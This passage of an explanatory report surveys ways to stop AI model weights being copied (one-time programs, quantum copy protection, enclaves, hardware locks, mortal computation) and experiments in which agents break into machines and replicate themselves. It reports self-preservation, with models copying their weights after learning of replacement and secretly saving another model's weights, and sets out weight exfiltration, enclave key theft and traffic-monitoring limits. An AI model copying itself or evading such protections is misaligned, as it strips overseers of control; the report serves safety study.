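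This would be wildly impractical for a language model. If the model's vocabulary has about 130,000 tokens, each token takes 17 bits to specify, so a 1,000-token prompt would need 17,000 one-time memories. If each run produced one token, the next token would need another encrypted circuit and another set of memories. But the construction shows that copy protection can depend entirely on a device that performs no computation. Broadbent and colleagues see this as an advantage, because engineers can check a simple device for flaws more easily, and manufacturers could mass-produce it without knowing which programs it would protect.

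### Quantum copy protection

Quantum physics offers another way around the argument, because a quantum state, unlike a file, can't in general be copied. *Uncloneable Cryptography* (Sattath, 2022) gives a short proof of this result, the no-cloning theorem. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be in the state |0⟩, |1⟩ or a combination of them such as |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. Quantum operations are linear, so their effect on a combination follows from their effects on its parts.

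Suppose a machine copies |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. By linearity, it must turn |+⟩ into

(|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2.

Two real copies of |+⟩ would instead be in the state

½(|0⟩|0⟩ + |0⟩|1⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩).

These states are different, so no machine can copy all three.

The physicist Stephen Wiesner used this around 1969 to design money that nobody could counterfeit. In his scheme, a bank prepares each qubit in a banknote in one of four states and keeps a private record of the states it chose. The bank can check the note against its record, but a forger who doesn't know the states can't duplicate them.

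A program is harder to protect than a banknote because the user also has to be able to run it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson began the formal study of this problem in 2009. Coladangelo and colleagues later found a scheme for a large class called compute-and-compare programs, which apply a function to their input and check whether the result matches a particular target. The simplest kind checks whether the input is the right password. To protect a password checker, the vendor picks a random string and encodes each of its bits in a qubit in one of two ways, depending on the password. The user receives the qubits and a hash of the string, which makes it possible to recognise the string without being told what it is.

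To test a guess, the user uses it to choose how to read the qubits, then compares hashes. The right password recovers the string, and a wrong one almost always produces something else. A pirate who doesn't know the password can't divide the qubits between two people so that both can reliably recover the string once they learn the password.

This was the first copy-protection scheme with any proof of security in a standard cryptographic model, but the proof guarantees only that a pirate will fail at least about once in 10,000 attempts.

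*New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (Aaronson, Liu and colleagues, 2020) covers many more programs by making a stronger assumption. The scheme starts with a quantum token that can sign either the bit 0 or the bit 1, but not both, because reading out one signature destroys the other. The vendor splits the program's answer, *f*(*x*), into a random mask *H*(*x*) and a masked answer *f*(*x*) ⊕ *H*(*x*). The operation ⊕ flips the bits of one string wherever the other has a 1, so applying the mask again recovers *f*(*x*).

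One black box gives the mask to anyone who submits a signature on 0, and another gives the masked answer to anyone who submits a signature on 1. An honest user can use both boxes repeatedly, because a quantum computer can submit a signature without reading it and so leave the token intact. If a pirate made two working programs, each would have to use both boxes. Someone could then intercept a signature on 0 from one program and a signature on 1 from the other, but the token prevents anyone from obtaining both.

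The black boxes are the weak point, since users must be able to query them but not look inside. In practice vendors would have to replace them with obfuscated programs, and the scheme's security would then be a conjecture. Prabhanjan Ananth and Rolando La Placa showed that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, some specially constructed programs can't be copy-protected by any scheme, even though nobody could learn them from their outputs. Gunn and Movassagh wrote in January 2025 that researchers knew how to protect only a few specific functions without black boxes.

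Gunn and Movassagh aim for something closer to the one-time program, and the programs they want to protect include generative AI models. In their scheme, the program is an ordinary obfuscated file that users can copy, but each run uses up a small quantum token that they can't copy. Copying the file therefore doesn't give them more runs. The token's size doesn't depend on the program, so a modest quantum device might be enough even for a large model.

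Broadbent and colleagues showed that quantum information alone can't produce one-time programs when the output is fully predictable. A user can run the program, note the answer and then reverse every step to restore the token, because reading an answer that was already certain doesn't disturb the token. Gunn and Movassagh avoid this by requiring random output, so that reading it disturbs the token.

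Language models usually choose their words partly at random, but the proof requires highly unpredictable output for every input, and a yes-or-no answer has at most one bit of unpredictability. The proof also treats the obfuscated file as a black box, and no obfuscation method with strong security claims can yet handle a program the size of a language model at a usable speed.

### What the outputs give away

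Even perfect copy protection can't stop users from reproducing a program they can learn by running it. Suppose a protected program computes *f*(*x*) = *ax* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are secret. Running it on 0 gives *b*, and running it on 1 gives *a* + *b*. The user can then write an equivalent program and copy it freely, without tampering with the original. Aaronson pointed out in 2009 that this applies to every learnable program, whatever physics the protection relies on, because users must see a program's outputs for it to be useful.

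It isn't clear that a large language model is learnable in this strict sense. It has billions of weights, and nobody has shown how to recover all of them from its answers. Distillation is easier, because it only trains a new model to imitate the original's outputs. Someone might send the coding assistant 100,000 programming requests, record the replies and train another model to give similar ones. The imitation would be approximate, and might do well on requests like those in its training data but differ from the original on unusual ones. Small differences can add up over a long task.

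An approximate imitation may be enough for a company that wants to sell a cheaper coding assistant. It would be less useful to an agent trying to preserve itself, since a model trained on the agent's replies about README files might learn to write good documentation without acquiring the agent's goals. Copy protection could therefore stop an agent from copying itself exactly but still leave its owner open to commercial imitation. To slow distillation, the owner has to limit who can collect outputs and how many they can collect. One-time tokens would do this automatically, because each run uses one up.

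### Encrypted weights and secure enclaves

Companies don't need quantum computers to make copying harder. They can already use a secure enclave, a part of a chip built to run code and hold keys that the rest of the machine can't read. A company that wants to run its model on someone else's machine would typically do it like this:

1. The company encrypts the weights and sends the file to the machine.
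2. The enclave uses a key built into the chip to sign a statement of which software it is running.
3. The company's key server checks the signature and the software, then sends the decryption key to the enclave.
4. The enclave decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases only the outputs.

If the coding assistant ran this way, its commands would still execute outside the enclave. RepliBench tests, among other things, whether an agent can copy model weights off a machine. Here the agent would get only an encrypted file unless it also found a flaw in the approved software.

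*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) compared ten AI chips and found that only two, Nvidia's H100 and H200, support enclaves. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) lists further obstacles on phones and other small devices, including limited secure memory and difficulty supporting models from other companies. Fully homomorphic encryption would avoid the need for an enclave, but Clifford and colleagues consider it impractical for wide use.

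Enclaves have done a poor job of protecting secrets from people with physical access to the machine. Since 2025, academic researchers have shown that fairly inexpensive equipment placed between a server's processor and its memory can extract secrets from enclaves made by the largest chip companies. In some attacks, they obtained the keys that enclaves use to sign statements about themselves. Anyone with such a key can make an ordinary computer pass as a genuine enclave, and a key server that relied on the signature alone would send it the decryption key. The chip companies usually respond that they don't design enclaves to withstand this kind of attack.

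An agent can't attach equipment to a memory chip, so these attacks matter less for self-copying than for theft. But an agent could use a stolen signing key from anywhere, and it might persuade or pay someone to do the physical work. Enclaves therefore work best when the agent is confined to software and the owner guards the building.

### Keys from manufacturing differences

An encrypted model on a phone or laptop needs a decryption key, and an attacker who has the device may be able to read a stored key from its memory. A physical unclonable function lets the device avoid storing the key. It is a circuit with tiny manufacturing differences that distinguish each chip and are hard to reproduce, so the device can derive the key from its own hardware when needed.

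Ordinary memory can supply a key specific to one chip. When a chip powers on, each cell of its SRAM, a fast type of memory, settles at 0 or 1. Many cells tend to settle at the same value each time because of slight imbalances in their transistors, and the resulting pattern differs from chip to chip. A few cells change between readings, so software applies error correction before turning the pattern into a key.

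Li and Merchant survey 37 designs that obtain such patterns through software alone, on devices that people already own. In one of them, researchers ran a graphics chip faster than its rated speed and recorded the errors it made when multiplying matrices. Responses from different chips differed in 55.6 per cent of their bits, close to the ideal of half. When researchers repeated the reading on the same chip, 9.9 per cent of the bits changed, far too many to use the response as a key without correction. Li and Merchant caution against comparing the designs too closely, since researchers tested them under different conditions.

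Some designs are also awkward to use. If a pattern appears only when the memory powers up, software can't read it again while the device is running. Slower responses would make a phone take longer to open its model, and less reliable ones would mean it sometimes fails to open it.

A key like this makes the stored file useless on another device, but it doesn't protect the model while it runs. Unless the chip also has an enclave or something similar, the device has to put the decrypted weights in memory, where anyone with full control of the machine can read them. An agent with root access might therefore copy the decrypted weights, even though it would get only an encrypted file if it could read nothing but the disk.

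### Locking a model to particular chips

Clifford and colleagues tried to make models hard to use on unapproved hardware without special security circuits. Their methods are either hard locks, which make a model useless on such hardware, or soft locks, which make it slower or less accurate.

A hard lock scrambles the weights with a fingerprint taken from the approved hardware. Three ways of scrambling were tested on a small network that sorts pictures into ten categories. The network was 95.4 per cent accurate with the right fingerprint, the same as without a lock, and 10 per cent accurate with any other, the same as random guessing.

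Unscrambling happens only when the model loads, so the lock doesn't slow it down afterwards. Unscrambling the test network took between 0.3 and 2.7 seconds of processor time with unoptimised code. Clifford and colleagues expect this time to grow in proportion to the number of weights. The test network has more than 10 million weights, so a model with 8 billion would take up to 800 times as long, or between about four and 36 minutes with the same code.

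The lock's strength depends on the fingerprint. One version counts how many clock cycles a graphics chip needs to add numbers repeatedly. The result has at most 20 bits, so there are only about a million possibilities. At 0.3 seconds per guess, one processor could try them all in less than four days, and a thousand processors would need about five minutes. Two different products, the RTX 3090 and the RTX A6000, also gave the same count, so this lock can tie a model to a family of chips but not to one machine.

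Another fingerprint uses the small rounding errors that chips make in arithmetic. These errors differ between chip models and software versions, so a routine software update could lock out a legitimate user. The strongest option is a physical unclonable function based on a graphics chip's memory, which can supply 256 bits or more, too many to guess.

For weaker fingerprints, Clifford and colleagues found a way to make each guess at the key take more computation. Decrypting ordinary encrypted weights with a wrong key produces evenly spread numbers, whereas real weights cluster around zero, so an attacker can spot a wrong guess without running the model. The owner can transform the weights before encrypting them so that wrong keys also produce realistic-looking numbers. The attacker then has to run the model to check each guess, which takes more computation for a larger model.

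Soft locks exploit features that only some chips have. For instance, certain chips run faster when many of a model's weights are zero. The owner can train a model to work normally with one proportion of zeros and fail with another. In one test, an image network kept its 93 per cent accuracy in the approved form but lost 83 percentage points in the unapproved form.

An attacker can often recover the accuracy by imitating the approved chip in software, but the model then runs more slowly. For OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, imitation reduced the processing rate from 4,692 to 2,468 tokens per second in the test with zeros. That might deter a company planning to sell the model cheaply, but a copy running at half speed could be enough for an agent trying to survive by copying itself. Retraining the image networks removed some soft locks after about five passes through the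 data, while others still lowered accuracy after retraining. In some cases, adding random noise to the weights restored much of the performance.

Clifford and colleagues say that none of their locks is secure on its own. They assume an attacker who has the locked file but not the approved hardware, as is the case for many thieves. An agent running on the approved hardware has an advantage over such an attacker, because the machine unlocks the weights every time the agent loads.

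### A model built into a chip

In February 2026 the Canadian start-up Taalas announced the HC1, a chip with the weights of one language model, Llama 3.1 8B, built into its physical structure. According to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, the chip measures 815 square millimetres and has about 53 billion transistors. The HC1 stores and uses the weights in the same place, whereas a general-purpose chip spends much of its time and energy repeatedly fetching them from memory.

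Taalas claims 17,000 tokens per second for each user, based on its own tests, and heise online reached almost 16,000 with the company's public chatbot. Nvidia's figures put the same model at about 230 on an H200, and independent tests measured 1,936 on hardware from the chip company Cerebras. At 17,000 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes about three hundredths of a second. Hardwiring makes the model harder to change, but it also helps an agent work far faster than people can follow.

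The speed came with a loss of quality because Taalas heavily quantised the weights, rounding them so that each takes less space. *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's description of the model as "aggressively quantized, combining 3-bit and 6-bit parameters". Taalas acknowledged that the results were somewhat worse than on ordinary graphics chips and planned to use a standard 4-bit format in its next generation.

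Users can't replace the model in an HC1 with another, but they can change how much text it takes in at once and add low-rank adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model's behaviour. If a layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W*, the adapter changes the calculation from *Wx* to *Wx* + *BAx*, where *A* and *B* are much smaller matrices. For a *W* with 4,096 rows and columns, *A* might have 16 rows and *B* 16 columns. Together they would have 131,072 weights, less than 1 per cent of the 16.8 million in *W*.

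An operator can therefore retrain a model fixed in silicon, within limits. An agent that could write its own adapter could also modify itself. The adapter is an ordinary file, so anyone with access can copy it.

Taalas has to make a new chip to build a different model into the hardware. SiliconANGLE reports that, according to the company, only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change and tape-out takes about two months. Tape-out is when a finished design goes to the factory, so manufacturing may add to that time. A Russian news report, *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), gives two months for the whole process. By either account, changing the model would take much longer than a software update, but a company wouldn't be stuck with the same model for years.

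The chip maker AMD (2026) announced in August that it had agreed to buy Taalas, and *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* reported in November that it had completed the purchase. The price could reach $2.9 billion, including $1.4 billion in conditional payments. AMD plans to combine the technology with its graphics chips and says it can run models faster and more efficiently. The purchase suggests that some buyers will accept less flexible models in return for speed, even if they don't care about preventing copies.

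The HC1 itself doesn't prevent any copying, because Meta lets people download the weights of its Llama 3.1 8B model. An agent running on the chip could copy the model by downloading those weights to an ordinary computer.

A similar chip with secret weights and no way to export them would be a stronger barrier, because the agent's software would have nothing to copy. A thief might still take the chip apart layer by layer and examine it under a microscope, or steal the company's design file. The company would also keep that file and could order more chips.

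### Mortal computation

The analogue machines Hinton has in mind would have no file to copy. In his 2022 paper on the forward-forward algorithm, he called this approach mortal computation, because what a machine has learned is lost with its hardware. His aim was to save energy.

A digital chip uses enough power to make every bit clearly a 0 or a 1, and multiplying two *n*-bit numbers takes on the order of *n*² operations on single bits. An analogue chip can multiply by letting electricity flow. If each weight is a conductance *G* (a measure of how easily current passes through a component) and each input is a voltage *V*, the current through the component is *GV*. Currents that meet in a wire add up, so the total in wire *j* is

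*I*ⱼ = Σᵢ *G*ᵢⱼ*V*ᵢ.

This is the sum that a neural network calculates most often, and the circuit computes it in one step. But components vary slightly from chip to chip, so the same settings produce different results. A mortal computer would learn to work with its own variations, which would make its settings of little use on any other machine.

The chip's unknown variations make training difficult. Networks usually learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. That requires an exact description of what the network did on the way forward, which nobody has for such a chip.

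Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm as an alternative. The network processes real data, such as an image of a 7 with the label "7", and false data, such as the same image with the label "4". Each layer has its own measure of "goodness", the sum of the squares of its activities *y*ⱼ. The layer estimates the probability that the data is real as

*p* = σ(Σⱼ *y*ⱼ² − θ),

where θ is a threshold and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Each layer adjusts its weights to raise its goodness for real data and lower it for false data. It then rescales its activities before passing them on, so that the next layer can't simply reuse the same total. No layer needs to know exactly how the others work, so the method could train a chip that nobody can describe precisely.

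Hinton simulated the algorithm on digital computers. It came close to backpropagation at recognising handwritten digits, but was somewhat slower and slightly less accurate on several of the small problems he tried. These results show that a network can learn without backpropagation, but not that the method would work for a large language model.

A bigger drawback is that mortal computers couldn't share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights, as identical digital copies can. A change that helps one machine could harm another, so they would have to teach each other by example, much as in distillation. Companies couldn't start another instance in seconds or back up what a machine had learned. They also couldn't test one system and assume that the next would behave the same way, since each would have learned separately.

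Most existing analogue hardware runs programs that can still be copied. In 2023, researchers at IBM ran a speech-recognition network with about 45 million weights on five analogue chips. They had trained it digitally and then written the weights to the chips, so anyone with access to the original file could copy it. Systems that learn in the physical device itself have mostly handled small tasks, such as recognising digits or vowels. By 2026, no published analogue system had come close to training a model like the one behind the coding assistant.

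Mortal computation is therefore the only one of these methods that would stop owners from copying their own models, but it is also the furthest from practical use. The others could give whoever controls the approved hardware some say over who else can run the model. The table below compares the methods' effects on copying by an agent running on the protected system, by an outside thief and by the model's owner. It leaves out distillation, which remains possible for anyone who can collect enough outputs.

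| Method | Copying by the agent | Copying by a thief | Copying by the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | Easy with access to the weights and another machine | Easy with access to the weights | Easy |
| One-time program with hardware tokens | Copies won't run without new tokens | Copies won't run without new tokens | Easy, but each run needs new tokens |
| Quantum copy protection | Impossible in theory for some programs; no working version for a large model | Same as for the agent | Easy, because the owner keeps the original |
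| Weights encrypted to an enclave | Needs a software flaw, a stolen key or human help | Possible through physical attacks | Easy |
| Key from a physical unclonable function | Stored file useless elsewhere; weights exposed if the agent can read working memory | Stored file useless without the device | Easy, with a new key for each device |
| Hard lock | Possible if the agent can read the unlocked weights | Ranges from a few days' guessing to infeasible | Easy, with a new lock for each type of chip or device |
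| Soft lock | Possible, but the copy may run at half speed | Possible, but slower or after retraining | Easy |
| HC1 with public weights | Easy by downloading the same model | Easy by downloading the same model | Easy as a file; a new chip requires manufacturing |
| Similar chip with secret weights | No electronic way to read the weights, if the design leaves it out | Requires taking the chip apart or stealing the design file | Easy as a file; a new chip requires manufacturing |
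| Mortal computation | No usable file to copy | Requires taking the machine itself | Not possible; each new machine must learn or be taught |

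## What experiments show about agents copying themselves

Most AI agents run on ordinary chips without copy protection. Since late 2024 several research groups have tested whether agents can copy themselves, and the success rates range from 0 to 90 per cent. Much of that spread comes from differences in test setup. An agent that finds its weights in a folder and already has a login for another machine only has to copy some files and start a program. If it has no login, it has to break into the other machine first, and it can't copy itself at all without its weights.

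Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, separate an agent's capability to replicate from its propensity, meaning whether it would try. In most of the experiments, researchers told the agent to copy itself, so the results measure only capability.

### Copying with the files in reach

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published an early test of self-copying, described in Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*. They gave two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion weights) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (72 billion), software for issuing commands to the operating system and told them to copy themselves. Over ten trials, Llama produced a separate working copy 50 per cent of the time and Qwen 90 per cent.

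The agents had to work out the procedure themselves. They usually began by exploring the machine to find the files and programs that made them up, then made a plan and revised it when something failed. Some killed conflicting programs or restarted the computer to clear an error, which the researchers hadn't expected. The Fudan group later tested 32 systems, 11 of which succeeded in copying themselves. Air and colleagues note that the fairly small model Qwen2.5-32B succeeded 70 per cent of the time, but that it had direct access to the machine it was copying itself to.

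Black and colleagues tested the parts of self-copying separately. Their benchmark, RepliBench, has 86 tasks in 20 families, which cover the four stages from obtaining resources to keeping a copy running. The models could start machines at cloud providers, write programs that spread by themselves and extract model weights from systems with simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that some providers require and to set up a copy robust enough to last.

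The best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. The score, called pass@10, is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, it equals

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰,

which exceeds one half once *p* is above about 6.7 per cent. A model could therefore pass this mark on a task that it fails about 14 times in 15. That is a fair standard if an agent can retry unnoticed, but a generous one if a failed attempt alerts somebody.

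Being able to complete each stage of replication also doesn't guarantee that an agent can complete the whole process. If each of four stages works half the time, all four will work in only about 6 per cent of attempts. The AI Security Institute later reported that success on its replication tests had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent, but cautioned that models might not do as well under real conditions.

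### Adding a break-in

Air and colleagues at the security lab Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in May 2026 and required the agent to break into the second machine. In a single prompt, they told it to take over the target, obtain login details and install a complete working model there, along with its scaffold. The agent could run any command without asking for approval. It had to exploit one planted weakness, of a common and fairly easy kind, and faced no other defences. A run succeeded if the newly installed model answered a request.

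The table gives the results for the first target. Air and colleagues leave refusals out of their success rates, but the last column counts refusals as failures.

| Model running the agent | Model it installed | Successes, leaving out refusals | Success rate counting refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
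| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

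The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that success rates rose from 6 to 81 per cent in one year. The figures are for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released nine months apart. With 36 runs each, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are roughly 2 to 18 per cent for the older model and 65 to 90 per cent for the newer one, so the improvement is much too large to be luck. Comparisons between open-weight and closed models are less reliable because the two groups used different scaffolds.

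Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64 per cent of the runs it didn't refuse. It then had to hand over to a second agent, which did the copying. That agent found the model's files in only 26 per cent of runs, even though they were on the machine where it had started.

Some copies then made copies of their own. In the main version of this experiment, the researchers started each new stage from the saved state of a machine that an agent had already taken over. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 per cent of runs against a second target and 6 per cent against a third. Without these saved states, an agent with one attempt at each target would succeed against all three about once in a thousand tries (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001).

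The smaller Qwen3.6-27B did complete such a chain without help. The researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one prompt to an agent on the first. The agent took over the second machine and installed a copy of itself, which did the same to the third, and so on. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it. They had set up each machine so that the agent could find the next one, and put a security weakness on every target.

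A copy that fails against one machine can try another. If a copy attacks *n* machines before someone removes it, and each attack succeeds with probability *p*, it leaves *np* new copies on average. The number of copies tends to grow only if *np* is greater than 1. At Qwen3.5-122B's success rate of 19 per cent, each copy would have to attack at least six machines, compared with two at a rate of 81 per cent. The machines would also have to be as vulnerable as the one in the test and powerful enough to run the model, which in this case used two data-centre graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each.

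In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) gave their agent more targets and more time. A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one computer to another. Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop them by fixing the weaknesses those attacks use. The worm in this study used an open-weight model to work out an attack for each machine it reached. The researchers released it on an isolated network of 33 machines with the kinds of weaknesses common in company networks, and let it run for seven days without intervening.

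Over 15 such runs, the worm took control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 61.8 per cent of the network. The longest line of copies reached seven generations. The worm also exploited three weaknesses made public after the model's training ended, by reading the published warnings about them.

The worm's model was small enough to run on one graphics processor, and earlier evaluators had dismissed such models as too weak for this work. Guan and colleagues argue that small models can reason well enough but lack technical knowledge, so they wrote a scaffold that supplies that knowledge when the model needs it, divides the attack into phases and records what the worm has found. Some of the worm's success therefore comes from software that people designed to help it spread.

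People also chose to release it. Similarly, experts interviewed about Palisade's experiment for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried less about an AI spreading on its own initiative than about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks.

### What the closed models installed

Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful agent in Palisade's experiment, copied another company's model rather than itself. It ran on remote servers and sent commands to the test machine over the internet, so it had no access to its own weights. The researchers gave it the weights of Qwen3.5-122B to install instead. Its 81 per cent success rate is therefore how often it broke into a machine and set up Qwen.

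This is the same barrier that separates the coding assistant from its weights. In this experiment, Claude was better than Qwen at every stage both could attempt, but only Qwen could copy itself, because its weights were on the machine. If Claude's weights had been there too, most of the work would have been the same, though the file might have been larger and harder to run. Where a company keeps its weights is a deployment choice, and here that choice prevented an agent with most of the necessary skill from copying itself.

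Such an agent could still do harm despite the barrier. The installed model received Claude's instructions along with the scaffold, so it could continue the same task, though perhaps less well. A person who wanted to spread a harmful agent might not care which model it used, but an agent trying to preserve its own goals would care more, because Qwen would have only the information in the instructions.

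The barrier also depends on the company keeping its weights secure. Air and colleagues report that autonomous replication no longer triggers one of Anthropic's higher levels of safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it. Both changes make other security measures more important for preventing agents from accessing their weights, though neither change gives them that access.

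### The size of the file

A large model is also hard to move discreetly. At one byte per weight, Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 122 GB, and sending that much to every newly captured machine would be conspicuous on many office networks. Each transfer would take about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, but more than 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* raises the same objection even for models of only a few gigabytes, especially if several machines have to exchange data constantly to run one model together.

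The objection holds only if someone monitors the traffic and can react in time. It is also weaker for open-weight models, because the new machine can download the weights from a public site. In some of Palisade's successful runs, the agent did this without the researchers suggesting it. The download is just as large, but a developer trying the model would download the same files.

Some agents can copy themselves without copying model weights. Guan and colleagues' worm installed a model only on machines with a graphics processor. On weaker machines it installed just the scaffold, which sent prompts to a model on a machine the worm had already captured. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes agents such as OpenClaw, which consist of an open-source scaffold and a few text files and rely on an outside model. Such an agent could copy itself by copying the text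 files. If it used a company's model, though, the company could cut off every copy it identified.

File size matters most for closed models, whose weights nobody can download. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion weights, takes up more than a terabyte, and a closed model of similar size would be about as hard to move. If a company let only 1 GB a day leave the machines that held such a model, an agent using the whole allowance would need almost three years to get a terabyte out. The same limit would allow about half a million 500-token answers a day, at four bytes per token. A popular service would need a higher limit, which would let an agent copy the weights out faster, so the company would have to balance security against how many customers each group of machines could serve.

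### Small models on household devices

Smaller models are easier to move, and many more machines can run them. Zhou and Freeman, from the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in AI, consider whether a small model could spread through cheap devices such as smart ovens and TV streaming boxes. Their study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (12 October 2026), tests several of the necessary steps separately.

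The first experiment tested whether a small model could get a model running on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on 8 of 9 types, which ranged from small computing boards to data-centre chips. When it could read notes left by earlier instances, its success rate rose from 45 per cent to 84 per cent by the fifth generation, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. The model's weights didn't change, so the improvement came from the notes.

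The devices were very slow. The researchers split another model, Gemma 4 26B, across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 500-token answer would take about 21 minutes.

To test spreading, the researchers used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, and left them open so that the agent had no security to overcome. GLM-5.2 set up a working model on all eight in four of five trials, and on seven in the other. GLM-5.2 itself was far too large to run on the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B on them, the small model that Taalas built into its chip. None of the other open-weight models tested could complete the sequence without direction from GLM-5.2.

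In Zhou and Freeman's study, no small model copied itself from one household device to another. The models that could complete the whole sequence didn't fit on the devices, and those that fitted made mistakes when they had to combine the steps. As Tom's Hardware points out, the study also didn't test whether a model could get past real security controls.

Zhou and Freeman expect models of up to 30 billion weights to match GLM-5.2's ability on this task by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. They say small replicators that carry their own weights "may be possible soon after". They estimate the rate of improvement from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general ability.

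A trend in general ability is only a rough guide to when a model will complete a particular task. In Palisade's experiment, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4 succeeded a third of the time. Qwen3.6-35B succeeded 13 per cent of the time, while the previous model of the same size never did. This suggests that success can appear quite suddenly, so the forecast could be wrong in either direction. The forecast also concerns the simplified test, and a model that passed it would still have to break into real devices and run on them.

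A self-copying agent would probably spread slowly. At the speed of the television boxes, Zhou and Freeman estimate that setting up Qwen3.5-9B on a new device would take 28 to 51 hours, and setting up Gemma would take 71 to 150. An ordinary worm can infect tens of thousands of machines in minutes. Tom's Hardware calculates that even at 28 hours per device, a single agent would take around 6,300 years to infect two million devices.

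The process could be faster than that figure suggests, because every new copy could share the work. If the number of copies doubled every 28 hours, it would pass two million after 21 doublings, or in less than 25 days. Real growth would be slower, since attempts would fail, owners would switch devices off, and a model that needs 15 boxes can't run on one. But a slow start only helps defenders a little if nobody notices it. Zhou and Freeman add that such a replicator would be hard to shut down because it would have no central server.

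Even two million captured devices wouldn't provide much computing power. Zhou and Freeman estimate that they could do about as much work as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips if each group of 15 devices ran one instance of Gemma.

### When nobody asks for a copy

None of these experiments shows whether the coding assistant would make a copy of itself while drawing its diagram. A test of that would need a task that doesn't mention copying but gives the agent the opportunity and some reason to copy itself.

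In a 2025 study summarised by Air and colleagues, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory gave agents access to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines with software that starts and stops programs across them. The researchers put the agents under operational pressure that made copying useful, but didn't ask for copies. More than half of the models tried to replicate.

That result is stronger evidence about propensity than anything in the Fudan or Palisade tests, but the cluster also made copying an obvious choice. A human administrator whose website was overloaded with visitors would start another instance, and the cluster's software exists partly to make that easy. An agent assigned to keep the site running may be doing its job when it does the same, even if it starts more instances than it needs. The copies would run on the operator's machines, and the operator could limit how many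 the cluster accepts. An agent that looked for a way around that limit would be more worrying.

Other tests have given agents a reason to protect a model. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that models in one test secretly saved another model's weights without being told to protect it. But it also reports that Google DeepMind traced many earlier findings about AI resisting shutdown to the wording of the prompts.

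The wording matters because a language model may continue a prompt about replacement as if it were the start of a familiar story. This doesn't make the behaviour safe, since a real user could write a similar prompt, and a copy made while playing a role works as well as any other. But a rate measured with one prompt may not hold for another, so to estimate how often deployed agents would try to copy themselves, researchers would need tests that resemble ordinary work, with prompts that vary as users' requests do.

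### What the models and the tests each contributed

The experiments support both sides of the argument about whether self-copying is a fixed property. Models have become much better at the skilled parts of copying themselves, such as finding a weakness, repairing a failed installation and adapting to unfamiliar hardware. Developers can't easily remove these skills, because programmers want them in a coding assistant. But the researchers also supplied things that can be withheld in deployment, above all readable weights and a machine to run them on. The table lists what the models and the researchers each contributed.

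| Experiment | What the researchers supplied | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University | Instruction to copy, scaffold, access to the weights and the target | Identified its own files, planned the copy and fixed errors | 50% and 90% for the first two models; later, 11 of 32 systems |
| Black and colleagues | Separate tasks, some with simple security | Completed many parts of the process | Best model passed the 50% mark in 15 of 20 task families |
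| Air and colleagues, open-weight models | Instruction to break in and copy, readable weights, weak targets with suitable hardware | Broke in and installed itself | 0% to 33%, depending on the model |
| Air and colleagues, closed models | The same, but with another model's weights | Broke in and installed the other model | 0% to 81%, depending on the model |
| Guan and colleagues | Scaffold designed for spreading, network with planted weaknesses | Devised attacks and made copies for seven days | Copies on 61.8% of machines on average |
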